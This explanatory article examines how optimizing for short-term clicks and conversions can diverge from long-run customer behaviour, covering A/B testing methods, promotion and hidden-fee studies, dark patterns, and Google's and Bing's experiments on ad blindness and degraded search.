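# How optimizing for clicks and conversions affects people's later response

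## What short-term metrics measure and what they can miss

Companies that run websites, apps and advertising campaigns make many decisions by counting clicks or purchases. They show different visitors different versions of a headline, price or page layout, and keep the version with the higher count. Developers of AI chatbots can compare a model's answers the same way, counting return visits or thumbs-up ratings instead. These measures are appealing largely because they are available within minutes or days.

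What a person does half a year later is harder to count than an immediate click or purchase, and the two need not move together. In *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022) give the example of clickbait, a headline or thumbnail that promises more than the content gives. It raises clicks at first but later reduces the site's returning users and revenue. If such cases are common, they matter well beyond web design, because a system that chooses its messages by what people do after seeing them is a kind of persuader. Its lasting influence is any change in belief, habit or willingness to respond that a researcher could still measure weeks or months later. This raises the questions of whether systems optimized for immediate outcomes regularly lose lasting influence and, if they do, whether the loss makes them less dangerous.

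### One email, from showing to unsubscribing

A hypothetical shoe shop emails 10,000 past customers about half-price boots, with a countdown clock and the words "final hours". All 10,000 see the email, 500 click through to the shop's site, and 50 buy. Over the next month, ten of the buyers return their boots for a refund, and 100 people, most of whom bought nothing, unsubscribe.

The simplest measure of this email is its click-through rate (CTR). Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, a help page for advertisers, defines this as clicks divided by impressions, the number of times something is shown. The shop's CTR is therefore 500 out of 10,000, or 5 percent. According to Google's *Click*, the company's advertising system counts a click even if the person never reaches the advertiser's site, for instance because the site is down.

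A conversion is the action the seller or campaign wants, which here is a purchase but could also be a sign-up or a donation. Google's *Conversion rate* defines the rate as conversions divided by the interactions that could have led to them, so the rate for the boots is 50 out of 500, or 10 percent. Google's *About conversion adjustments* explains that an advertiser can retract a returned purchase, which removes it from the count, or restate it, which changes only its value. If the shop doesn't submit a correction, the ten returned pairs stay in the figures as sales.

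| Step | People | Does a click metric record it? | Does a conversion metric record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | 10,000 | Yes, as the base of the CTR | No |
| Click | 500 | Yes | Yes, as the base of the conversion rate |
| Purchase | 50 | No | Yes |
| Refund | 10 | No | Only if the shop reports it |
| Unsubscribe | 100 | No | No |

Suppose the shop had made the same offer in a plainer email without the clock, and that 400 people clicked, 45 bought, three returned their boots and 20 unsubscribed. The countdown email would still have more clicks and purchases, but customers would keep more boots from the plain one, 42 pairs to 40, and 80 more of them would stay on the list for future offers. Neither clicks nor purchases measure that difference in subscribers.

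Many real datasets record only clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines and images for its articles. The experiments recorded whether each reader clicked on the preview, but not whether that reader enjoyed the article or trusted the next headline less.

Social networks and video sites usually have nothing to sell on a given visit, so they rely on two other measures, engagement and retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention is whether people keep coming back, and platforms often track it as the number of daily active users. Engagement can rise while retention falls, just as clicks can rise along with unsubscribes.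 A video may hold someone's attention for ten minutes but leave them less inclined to open the app the next day.

### A/B tests and holdout groups

The shop would run an A/B test to compare its two emails fairly. Its software assigns each customer at random to one version, and the shop compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, and a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the emails.

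The shop could conclude nothing from 50 purchases against 45, because chance often produces gaps of that size. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, one in twenty visitors to a site buys, and the average purchase is $25. The site needs about 147,000 visitors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent change in revenue. The largest companies easily reach that number. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single test at Bing, Google or LinkedIn commonly includes more than a million users.

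Most tests ran for two weeks or less at the thirteen organizations behind *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019). One reason is that software teams often work in two-week cycles. Another is that most ideas fail (Kohavi and colleagues put the share at about two-thirds), so companies would rather try many briefly than a few at length. Neither reason has much to do with how long people take to change their habits.

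Long tests can also lose track of users. Many sites recognize a visitor by a cookie, a small file in the browser, but people delete cookies, switch from laptop to phone, or share a tablet with their children. Larsen and colleagues warn that a long test can lose more than 75 percent of its users this way. Some of these users are counted as new visitors when they return and get the other version, which makes the two versions harder to compare. Running a test longer may therefore produce worse evidence, at least on sites where people do not log in.

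Companies also have to wait for the later outcome. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) works out the timing for a retailer's email campaign much like the invented one. Customers enter the test over four weeks. Clicks arrive within a day or two, but the retailer allows each customer two weeks to buy, so at a review in week 2.8 only two in seven of the customers enrolled so far have had their full two weeks. A streaming service that enrolls new users over twelve weeks and wants to know who stays for 90 days has that answer for about a third of them at a review in month four. In both cases the company already has data on everyone's early behavior. It can wait for the outcome, or it can use the early behavior as a proxy metric, which is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome.

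A holdout group lets a company do both. The company launches the new version for nearly everyone but keeps a small random share of users on the old version, or on an altered one, for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues describe platform teams whose goals are based on such comparisons over 6 to 12 months. The longest-running public example is Facebook's. Since 2013, the company has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its users, starting the day they sign up. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) uses that group to study how advertising affects people over years.

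Users in a holdout may miss real improvements. According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to launching features in stages, most long holdouts end without anyone having learned anything. It recommends them only where a team has strong reason to expect people's reactions to change over time. A group that sees no ads can show the combined effect of all the ads, but not which ad caused it.

### How an early effect can develop

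An effect, in all of this work, is a difference between groups. If Y₁(t) is the average outcome at time t among people with the new version and Y₀(t) the average among people with the old one, the effect is

τ(t) = Y₁(t) − Y₀(t).

Larsen and colleagues argue for writing the effect, τ, as a function of time, t, because people learn and circumstances change. The short-run effect is τ over an ordinary test, which usually lasts days or weeks. The long-run effect is τ after people have had months to adapt.

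Papers differ in what they count as long-term. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) use 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to try to predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, takes as its standard problem predicting daily active users at six months from a week of engagement. It adds that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change being tested is a tweak to the model or its instructions.

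Suppose the shoe shop now sends countdown emails to one group and plain emails to another group of the same size every week. The plain group makes 100 purchases a week. The effect of the countdown emails can follow four patterns.

The countdown's effect can stay the same even when sales change. In week two, the countdown group makes 105 purchases and the other group makes 100. In December, when everyone buys more boots, the countdown group makes 126 and the other group makes 120, so the effect is still 5 percent. In the DoorDash data, Hartog and colleagues found that the gap between groups was much steadier from day to day than the sales-type figures themselves.

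The effect of a change can shrink over time, for example from 110 purchases against 100 without the change in week two to 102 against 100 in month six. One common cause is the novelty effect, which *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes as extra interest in a feature because it is unfamiliar. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, the gain in daily active users fell from 7 percent to 2.5 percent.

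A new layout's lead over the old one can grow over time, for example from 101 against 100 to 106 against 100. Regular customers may need weeks to get used to the new layout before it helps them, a pattern called the primacy effect.

An effect can also reverse in sign, for example from 108 against 100 in week two to 94 against 100 in month six. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives two simple examples. A price rise brings in more money until customers leave. A search engine with worse results gets more searches because people have to try again, until they give up on it. Ad blindness, which *Focus on the Long-Term* measures on Google's search pages, is a learned fall in people's tendency to look at or click ads. It can also push an early gain towards a loss. Reversals can go from bad to good too. A shop that sends fewer emails might sell less in the first month and more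 by the sixth. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought both kinds of reversal were rare.

A short test can pick the wrong version even if no effect reverses. Suppose the countdown email brings in 10 extra purchases a week at two weeks but only 2 by month six, while a third design brings in 5 throughout. Both beat the plain email at both dates, but a two-week test selects the countdown, and by month six the shop is selling three fewer pairs a week than it could. Knowing that the short-term and long-term effects have the same sign is therefore fairly weak reassurance when choosing among several promising options, which an optimizer does constantly as it compares thousands of messages.

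### Response, welfare and belief

"Long-run harm" can mean that people stop responding, that they are less satisfied or worse off, or that their beliefs and habits have changed. A message can cause one of these without the others.

Whether people keep responding is the easiest outcome to track, because the same logs record first and later clicks. *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?* reports a field experiment at a subscription retailer in which subscribers who were sent two emails half a month apart were 7.4 percent more likely to still be subscribers five months after the experiment began. The effect weakened but did not disappear after the emails stopped, which the paper presents as suggestive evidence of habit. However, these results only measure behavior, and people may keep subscribing out of habit without being any happier with the service.

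To find out whether people are better off, researchers have to ask them or offer them money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 53,166 Facebook users, some with ads and some without, money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. Users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than users without, which on its own might suggest that ads made the product worse. But the median user wanted $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely explanation is that ads send people to other sites, which reduces their time on Facebook without making it less valuable to them. The study could reliably have detected only a difference of $3.18 or more, so a small loss remains possible. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research.

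Comparing satisfaction among shoppers can also mislead. Chen points out that only buyers can be satisfied or dissatisfied with a purchase, and that the email itself affects who buys. If the countdown pushes hesitant customers into buying, its buyers may report more regret than the plain email's buyers because they are different sorts of people, even though no individual became less happy with the same boots.

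Beliefs and attitudes change the least in experiments that platforms have run. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Yet large ranking changes have typically shifted broad measures such as polarization and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks, roughly the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove platforms have no effect on attitudes, because publishers also adapt to what the ranking rewards, and experiments on individual users don't capture that.

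People can also stop responding to messages but keep the beliefs they got from them, and for persuasion this may be the more important case. A customer who has sent all of a shop's emails to the spam folder since March might still believe, because of those emails, that the shop is the cheapest in town. The shop would record that customer as lost, and would discover the belief only by asking about prices months later.

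## Sales won by discounts, pressure and hidden terms, 1990s to 2025

Some of the earliest research on the lasting effects of sales tactics was about the prices people expect shops to charge. In the early 1990s, many American makers of packaged goods were spending more and more on promotions, such as coupons, special displays and temporary price cuts. Managers could see sales rise within the week, but they could not see how years of promotions affected shoppers, who might come to see the reduced price as the normal one.

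### Shoppers who learned to wait

Mela, Gupta and Lehmann (1997), in *The Long-Term Impact of Promotion and Advertising on Consumer Brand Choice*, studied whether shoppers' responses to price and promotions changed over time, using eight and a quarter years of purchase records for one packaged product that households buy often. Over those years, advertising fell, promotions increased, and shoppers became more sensitive to both price and promotions, as the researchers had expected.

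*The Long-Term Impact of Promotions on Consumer Stockpiling Behavior* (Mela, Jedidi and Bowman, 1998) found that shoppers learned to "lie in wait" for good deals on a nonfood household product. As households saw more promotions, they became less likely to buy the product on any given shopping trip, but bought more of it when they did. The study used records that, according to Purdue News, covered more than 1,500 Midwestern households over eight years.

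A household that used to buy one $4 bottle of furniture polish a month might now wait for a sale every third month and buy three bottles at $3 each. Each sale looks like a success because the household buys three bottles at once, but the maker still sells it twelve bottles a year and takes in $36 instead of $48.

Jedidi, Mela and Gupta (1999), in *Managing Advertising and Promotion for Long-Run Profitability*, estimated that more price promotions reduced long-run profits for every brand in their model, while more advertising increased them for two. These papers all use records of what people later bought, but households were not randomly assigned to see more or fewer promotions. Rival products, shops and family incomes also changed over the eight years, so the role of promotions is an inference.

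*The Long-Term Effects of Price Promotions* (Pauwels, Hanssens and Siddarth, 2002) found virtually no permanent effects in weekly sales of a perishable and a storable product. This probably conflicts less with the findings of Mela and colleagues than it seems to. The 2002 paper tested whether a promotion shifts sales forever, whereas Mela and colleagues counted any effect that built up over months or years, even if it would eventually fade. Repeated promotions may therefore teach people to wait for the next one even if a single promotion has no permanent effect.

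### A deep discount for old and new customers

An experiment can separate the effect of a discount from other changes over time. *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) reports three experiments with a mail-order company that sold products similar to books or software. The company mailed two versions of a catalog to randomly chosen households. Both advertised the same items on sale, one at about 30 percent off the regular price and the other at about 60 percent off. The company then sent both groups the same catalogs, and for roughly two years the researchers tracked what people who had ordered from the test catalog bought.

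| | Established customers | New households, first test | New households, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogs mailed | 56,466 | 297,405 | 244,621 |
| Ordered at the moderate discount | 2.02% | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| Ordered at the deep discount | 3.19% | 0.38% | 0.40% |
| Months of follow-up | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Later items per buyer, moderate discount | 7.67 | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| Later items per buyer, deep discount | 6.89 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
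| Later price per item, moderate discount | $95.51 | $95.94 | $106.36 |
| Later price per item, deep discount | $84.86 | $92.30 | $95.49 |

The deep discount clearly outperformed the moderate one at first in all three tests. But established customers who bought at the deep discount later spent about $585 each, compared with $734 for those who bought at the moderate discount. Among new households, the deep discount brought in more buyers, and they also ordered more items per person later. The increase in later items per person was only marginally significant in the first test but clear in the repeat. A company that looked only at first orders would have overestimated the value of deep discounts for established customers and underestimated it for new ones.

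The loss among old customers has several possible causes, and not all of them involve a real change in behavior. One is that people brought purchases forward. If a customer of the invented shoe shop buys half-price boots in November instead of paying full price in January, part of November's gain comes out of January's sales. This effect should mostly wear off within a year, because the catalog's customers typically ordered about every 48 weeks. But later orders among deep-discount buyers were 13 percent lower than among the others in the first year and still 8 percent lower after that. Anderson and Simester attribute only about 2.5 percentage points of the overall 10.8 percent fall in items to purchases brought forward, and even that amount could be due to chance.

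The difference in customer mix explains far more, about 9 points. Buyers at the deep discount had previously placed an average of 4.66 orders with the company, compared with 5.58 for buyers at the moderate discount, so they would probably have bought less later anyway. Once the researchers accounted for past habits, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how many items they later bought. Most of the apparent loss of interest therefore came from attracting less interested customers, which a company should not count as damage.

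The fall in price per item remained after the same adjustment, with deep-discount buyers later choosing items that were $10.75 cheaper. The effect was largest, at about 15 percent, among customers who had previously bought expensive items, and these customers also became more likely to buy on sale. One likely reason is a lower reference price, the price a person regards as normal and compares others with. If so, a single catalog reduced what some people were willing to pay, and the effect lasted two years.

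New customers knew little about the company, so a very low price may have led them to expect good value from later catalogs. The results for established customers offer some support for this idea. Those who had ordered only once or twice, and not recently, behaved like newcomers, and the deep discount raised their later orders by about 26 percent. Anderson and Simester could not tell whether these people had formed a better opinion of the products or had merely come to expect low prices.

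It is also unclear whether the company lost money on its old customers, because the paper reports revenue and not profit. Its figures imply that every thousand deep-discount catalogs brought in about $5,360 in first orders for 68 items, while every thousand moderate-discount catalogs brought in about $3,970 for 32 items. On those orders alone, the deep discount was more profitable only if an average item cost the company less than about $38.

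### Fees that appear at the checkout

The early and later effects of a pricing change are unusually likely to point in opposite directions, and hiding part of a price seems to carry a particular risk of losing customers later. The ticket resale site StubHub had shown full prices from the start of browsing for more than a year and a half when it ran a test on several million people in August 2015. It randomly assigned half of its American visitors to see its fee, roughly 15 percent, only at checkout.

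In *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020), Blake, Moshary and colleagues found that visitors who saw the fee late were 14 percent more likely to buy a ticket during the experiment. They also chose more expensive tickets, often nearer the stage, and the site's revenue per visitor was almost 21 percent higher. Many people abandoned their purchase when the fee appeared, but the low initial prices had brought enough extra people to that point that sales still rose.

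Over the following twelve months, buyers who had seen the fee late were 3.3 percent less likely to stop using StubHub than buyers who had seen full prices. Blake and colleagues are cautious about this figure because the late fee changed who became a buyer, and because people learned from a first purchase that the site was reliable. Among people who had logged in before the experiment, including those who bought nothing during it, the difference was 0.65 percent and not statistically significant. Neither comparison suggests that showing the fee late drove customers away.

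The follow-up's more serious limitation is that StubHub started showing fees late to everyone on September 1, 2015, so people who had seen full prices in August now saw fees late too. The researchers could test whether encountering the tactic about ten days earlier made people leave, but not whether a site that hides its fees for years loses more customers than one that doesn't. Testing that would have required a holdout group that kept seeing full prices for a long time.

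Still, StubHub's customers showed little sign of learning from experience. Showing the fee late raised revenue by 15 percent among people who had visited the site at least ten times before the experiment, compared with about 22 percent among new visitors. After the whole site switched, buyers who had already encountered late fees in August spent about as much as those encountering them for the first time. The supermarket shoppers had a much better chance to adapt because they saw prices for the same product repeatedly. Most people buy concert tickets too rarely for that, and prices differ from event to event.

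Revealing fees late does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which showed its surcharge for 3D films only at the checkout. More people began to buy, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects canceled out. StubHub, by contrast, gained from revealing fees late and kept doing it, which counts against the idea that customers always put an end to such tactics by leaving.

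Some governments have acted against hidden fees. According to the University of California, Berkeley's article *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), Canada banned last-second fees on ticket sales. In 2019 the Canadian Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million over misleading fees and charged it $500,000 for the cost of the investigation. According to Deceptive Design, a website that tracks manipulative interfaces, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and other tactics, including countdown timers.

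### Sign-ups people did not mean to make

Buyers who are shown a fee late still know what they will pay before they finish. Other designs get conversions from people who do not want the product or do not realize they have agreed to anything. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) studies dark patterns, which are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, manipulate them or make it hard for them to express what they want.

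Luguri and Strahilevitz offered an identity-theft protection service to thousands of people who broadly resembled the American population. The service was fake, but participants believed they would have to pay for it. Some saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. Others faced mild pressure, such as an accept button marked as recommended beside a vague button for other options. A third group faced more aggressive pressure, with extra screens before they could refuse.

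Mild pressure more than doubled the share of people who signed up, and aggressive pressure nearly quadrupled it. The University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz teaches, reports that people who met the mild version were less likely to get angry. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore choose mild pressure, accepting fewer sign-ups to avoid most of the resentment. Complaints would then be an unreliable warning, since many people who signed up against their interests would not feel mistreated.

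The experiment doesn't show whether participants would have stayed calm after a real charge. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that the researchers never took any payments and told participants the truth at the end. There was no real seller who could gain or lose, and nobody discovered an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement, tried to cancel, or decided whether to deal with the same company again. The experiment measured anger immediately after the pressure, so any effect on later purchases is an inference from mood.

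Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign had a pre-ticked box on its online donation pages that turned a single gift into a recurring charge. From September 2020 the default was a donation every week until the election, and a second pre-ticked box could add a further donation. Donors who wanted to give once had to notice and untick the boxes, which became harder as the campaign surrounded the relevant text with bold capital letters.

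Shane Goldmacher reported the consequences in The New York Times in April 2021. During 2020 the Trump operation refunded 10.7 percent of the money it had raised through WinRed, which processed its online donations. Joe Biden's operation, which used a different processor, refunded 2.2 percent. In the last two and a half months of the year, Trump's campaign and the Republican Party committees working with it made more than 530,000 online refunds, worth $64.3 million. Biden's side made 37,000, worth $5.6 million. A Trump spokesman replied that donors had formally disputed fewer than 1 percent of transactions with their card companies.

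Refunds are a measured later response, unlike the anger in the laboratory, but they leave out people who never notice a charge or don't bother to ask for their money back. Campaigns also refund donations for ordinary reasons, such as exceeding the legal limit, and Trump's and Biden's donors differed in many ways besides the boxes they saw. The refund rates don't measure whether people who felt tricked gave less to later campaigns.

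Even so, the campaign kept almost nine-tenths of the money. It also had much of the rest available before the election, when it most needed it, and Goldmacher compared the refunded donations to an interest-free loan. Like a fraudster, who needs to succeed with each victim only once, a campaign with a fixed end date has less reason than a shop to worry about next year's goodwill.

Amazon had good reason to look beyond the first sale, because it sells Prime, its membership for faster delivery and video, as a continuing subscription. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and had knowingly made it difficult to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages. Employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC also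 alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would have reduced the company's income.

Tracking customers for longer corrects a short-sighted metric only if they can easily act on their dissatisfaction. A difficult cancellation process directly affects retention, the later response that a careful company would want to measure. Someone who gives up on the third page keeps paying and counts as retained, just like someone who loves the service. If a company tested this process against a simpler one for a year, it would probably see higher retention throughout and conclude that the difficult process worked.

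Amazon settled the FTC's lawsuit in September 2025, more than two years after it began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The $2.5 billion total was large for an FTC case, but it equaled roughly three weeks of Amazon's total subscription revenue, which was about $44 billion in 2024. These figures don't show how much Amazon had earned from unwanted memberships, so whether it lost money on them overall is unknown. The known cost came from a regulator, not from members who had learned to avoid the sign-up button.

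## Ad blindness from the first banners to Google's experiments, 1994 to 2015

People see far more web ads than sign-up pages, so ads give them many more chances to learn from disappointment. The first banners, rectangular picture ads that link to an advertiser's site, appeared on the online magazine HotWired in October 1994. Marketers still repeat the claim that 44 percent of the people who saw a banner there for the phone company AT&T clicked on it. By the end of the decade, a typical banner's CTR was well below 1 percent.

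A drop that large probably had more than one cause. Early web users clicked partly out of curiosity about what a banner did, which was bound to fade. Sites also added more ads, and the people who came online in 1999 were different from the enthusiasts of 1994. People may also have learned that banners rarely led anywhere useful and stopped looking at them. Only that learned response is ad blindness, and we can't tell from the click rates of the 1990s how much of the drop it explains.

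### Searchers who missed the banner

Jan Panero Benway of Rice University coined the term "banner blindness" in 1998 after a series of controlled tests. Participants searched web pages for specific items, and some of the information they needed was inside a bright, distinctive banner. They often missed it, even though designers make links stand out so that people will find them. They missed banners at the top of the page, far from the other links, more often than banners lower down.

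Benway's banners contained what the participants wanted, so nobody had a reason to reject them. This suggests people were skipping anything that looked like an ad, a habit they would have brought from other sites. But a short test can't confirm where the habit came from. Someone scanning a list of links may also overlook anything outside the list, whether or not it looks like an ad.

People also overlooked plain text ads, the kind that search engines show. *Text Advertising Blindness*, a later study that tracked participants' eyes, found that people overlooked text ads more often to the right of the results than above them. For Benway's banners, the top had been the worst place. Perhaps people learn where each kind of ad usually appears and stop looking there.

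An ad can also affect people who don't click on it. In 2000, Usability News cited a test by the market research firm Ipsos-ASI in which 40 percent of people could recall a static banner immediately afterwards, compared with 41 percent for a 30-second television commercial. Banners may therefore have kept much of their effect on memory while losing most of their clicks, though recall within minutes is weak evidence of what people remember a month later.

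### Telling novelty from learning

Fading curiosity and learned avoidance both make clicks fall, so a graph of clicks over time can't separate them. But learned avoidance should depend on how good the earlier ads were, while curiosity fades regardless. Good ads might produce ad sightedness, a learned rise in people's tendency to look at or click ads. Learned avoidance should also outlast its cause, so someone who has spent three months ignoring bad ads will probably go on ignoring ads for a while after they improve.

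Microsoft saw a novelty effect when it made the link to its email service, Hotmail, on the MSN home page open in a new window. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, suggest that the new window surprised people and that they tried the link several times to see it happen again. The extra clicks dwindled, but the long-run effect was still positive and Microsoft kept the change. In browsers other than Internet Explorer, most of the apparent gain was a measurement error. Those browsers often dropped the message that reported a click when a person left the page, and opening a new window gave the message time to arrive.

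Kohavi and colleagues warn that most suspected novelty and primacy effects are due to chance. Their example is a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups get exactly the same version. The graph appears to show a feature that starts well behind and catches up steadily for four days, and an engineer who had built such a feature would be tempted to conclude that people were getting used to it. When a change has no effect, the first day's result still has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the range that would be normal after three weeks, and the measured difference moves toward zero as data accumulate.

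Kohavi and colleagues found no Microsoft experiment in which novelty or primacy had turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. More often, significant gains grew and significant losses got worse. That is reassuring about ordinary changes to a website, but in one case at Microsoft, people could tell that the early numbers were misleading without waiting for them to reverse.

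### Worse search results, more searches

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. At the time, Bing's executives judged progress largely by the company's share of all searches and by revenue per search, so by their standards the bug was a major success.

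People with bad results had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked more useful than the rest of the page. Kohavi and colleagues break the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More queries per session can mean that people are struggling, while more sessions per user usually means that they like the search engine enough to return. An A/B test fixes the number of users in advance, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend aiming to raise sessions per user. They expect a search engine that makes gains like those from the bug to lose customers later, but they don't report measuring that loss.

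*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) measured how deliberately worsening search results changed user engagement. For 47 days in early 2011, a group of Microsoft's search users got results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm, while a similar-sized group kept the current one. The test included 2.2 million people. Someone in the first group who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's general home page at the top, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

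People in the group with worse results immediately worked harder, making 3.66 different queries per session on the first day, compared with 3.57 in the other group. Their number of sessions also rose for about three days, then began to fall. The gap between the groups became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, about when most companies would have ended the test. Over the whole experiment, people with worse results were active on 0.3 percent fewer days. They were no more likely to leave the search engine, and the average time between a person's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups.

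The overall effect was small partly because many people never noticed a difference. Most searchers look only at the top three results, and for many queries the old algorithm got those right. Song and colleagues therefore identified about 450 queries for which human judges had rated the old algorithm's top three results as much worse. They followed roughly 5,000 people in each group who first made one of these queries in the fourth week or later. Until then, the two sets of people had behaved alike. Within days, those who got the bad results had about 5 percent fewer daily sessions, and at the worst point they had as much as 20 percent fewer.

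For about a week, these people also made more queries, and longer ones, as they tried to get a decent answer. Then they searched less, and the share of their queries that were for sites they already knew, such as "facebook" or "amazon", rose from about 40 percent to as much as 64 percent. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of lost trust. People still used the search engine for easy searches but probably took harder questions elsewhere, though this is an inference because the experiment couldn't observe rival search engines.

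A statistical model that used 60 measurements of earlier behavior, including clicks and searches without a click, correctly predicted for 72 percent of regular users whether they would search more or less the following week. Predictions based only on the number of sessions in earlier weeks were little better than chance.

The effects of a bad experience could also last after it ended. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day experiment at Bing, which may be the one already mentioned. Afterward, both groups went back to the same version, and the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and more than three months later their use of Bing had not fully recovered.

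Bing's engineers reused the same groups of people for one experiment after another, so habits from an old test distorted the next one. They regarded these lingering effects as contamination and dealt with them by assigning people to new groups each time. Researchers at Google saw that the lingering difference between groups was what they wanted to measure.

### Why a longer test is not enough

Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang worked on the ads beside Google's search results. In *Focus on the Long-Term* and a companion article, they explain how they measured changes in people's willingness to click on those ads. Suppose Google shows one group its usual number of ads and another group more ads. The obvious way to measure a change is to run the test for three months and see whether the gap in clicks widens.

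But the gap can widen for reasons unrelated to learning. Version B has an effect from the first day, because the extra ads are usually less relevant and people click on a smaller share of them. The size of that effect can change during the test, because advertisers bring different ads in December and Google keeps updating its software. If the extra ads are worse in the third month, clicks in group B will fall even if nobody has learned anything.

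In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report that it was basically impossible to correct for this with statistics. Too many factors could alter the immediate effect, and the researchers could not predict which ones would. The learned effect was also usually much smaller than the immediate one, so a modest error in the correction could exceed the learned effect itself. Even a plausible correction would have relied on assumptions that executives had little reason to trust when making a major business decision.

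Their first solution was a post-period, in which both groups get version A after the test ends. Both groups then see the same kinds of ads in the same season from the same software, so any remaining difference between them must come from what they experienced earlier. Giving everyone the same version for a period before the test as well shows whether the groups started out alike.

A post-period measures the effect cleanly, but only after months of testing are over. It also has to be fairly short, because people who have learned to ignore ads may start to unlearn the habit once the ads improve.

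### The cookie-cookie-day comparison

To follow learning while it happened, the Google researchers added a second experiment that ran alongside the first. The method's awkward name comes from the cookies by which Google recognized browsers. It works like this:

1. Google picks a fixed group of cookies and shows them version B every day.
2. It sets aside a much larger pool of cookies that normally see version A.
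3. Each morning it draws a new random sample from the pool and shows that sample version B for one day only.
4. It compares the fixed group with that day's sample. Both see version B on the same day, but only the fixed group has a history with it.
5. The next day, the sample goes back to version A and Google draws another.

Because the pool is so large, hardly anyone in it sees version B often enough to learn from it. The daily samples therefore show how people with ordinary habits react to version B under that day's conditions. Invented click rates, in clicks per 100 ads, show how this separates the two effects:

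| Day | Version A every day | Version B today only | Version B every day | Immediate effect | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.80 | −4.0% | 0% |
| 45 | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.63 | −4.0% | −3.5% |
| 90 | 5.50 | 5.06 | 4.79 | −8.0% | −5.3% |

By day 90, a holiday season has made everyone click more, but it has also made the extra ads less appealing compared with the usual ones. An analyst with only an ordinary A/B test would see the gap between versions A and B grow from 4 percent to 13 percent. If the analyst attributed all of that growth to learning, they would conclude that people had become about 9 percent less willing to click, when the true figure is about 5 percent.

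Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In some groups people became less willing to click, and in others more willing. Each group's average moved quickly at first and then leveled off at a new equilibrium, and an exponential curve with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. If L(t) is the learned change in clicking after t days, the curve is

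L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L∞ is the change once learning is complete and k is the learning rate. A shared rate is useful because it allows an estimate of the final effect before people have finished learning. In the invented example, learning gets halfway to its final value every 45 days. It is three-quarters complete at day 90, so a learned fall of 5.25 percent on that day points to a final fall of 7 percent.

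These curves are group averages, so a 7 percent fall could mean that everyone clicks slightly less, or that one person in fourteen has stopped clicking on ads.

### What a learned fall costs

Google charges advertisers by the click, so its revenue is roughly the number of searches, times ads per search, times clicks per ad, times the average price of a click. The immediate effect of a change and the learned effect multiply. If R is the immediate change in revenue, and learning affects only the willingness to click, then

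1 + long-run change in revenue = (1 + R) × (1 + L∞).

Suppose an increase in ad load, the number of ads per page, immediately raises revenue by 5 percent, but people then learn to click 7 percent less. Revenue ends up at 1.05 × 0.93, or 0.9765 of its original level, a loss of 2.35 percent.

With the invented learning rate, revenue on day 14 would still be about 3.6 percent higher than before the change. That advantage would disappear around day 74, but because of the extra income earned by then, the company's cumulative gain would not become a net loss until about day 193.

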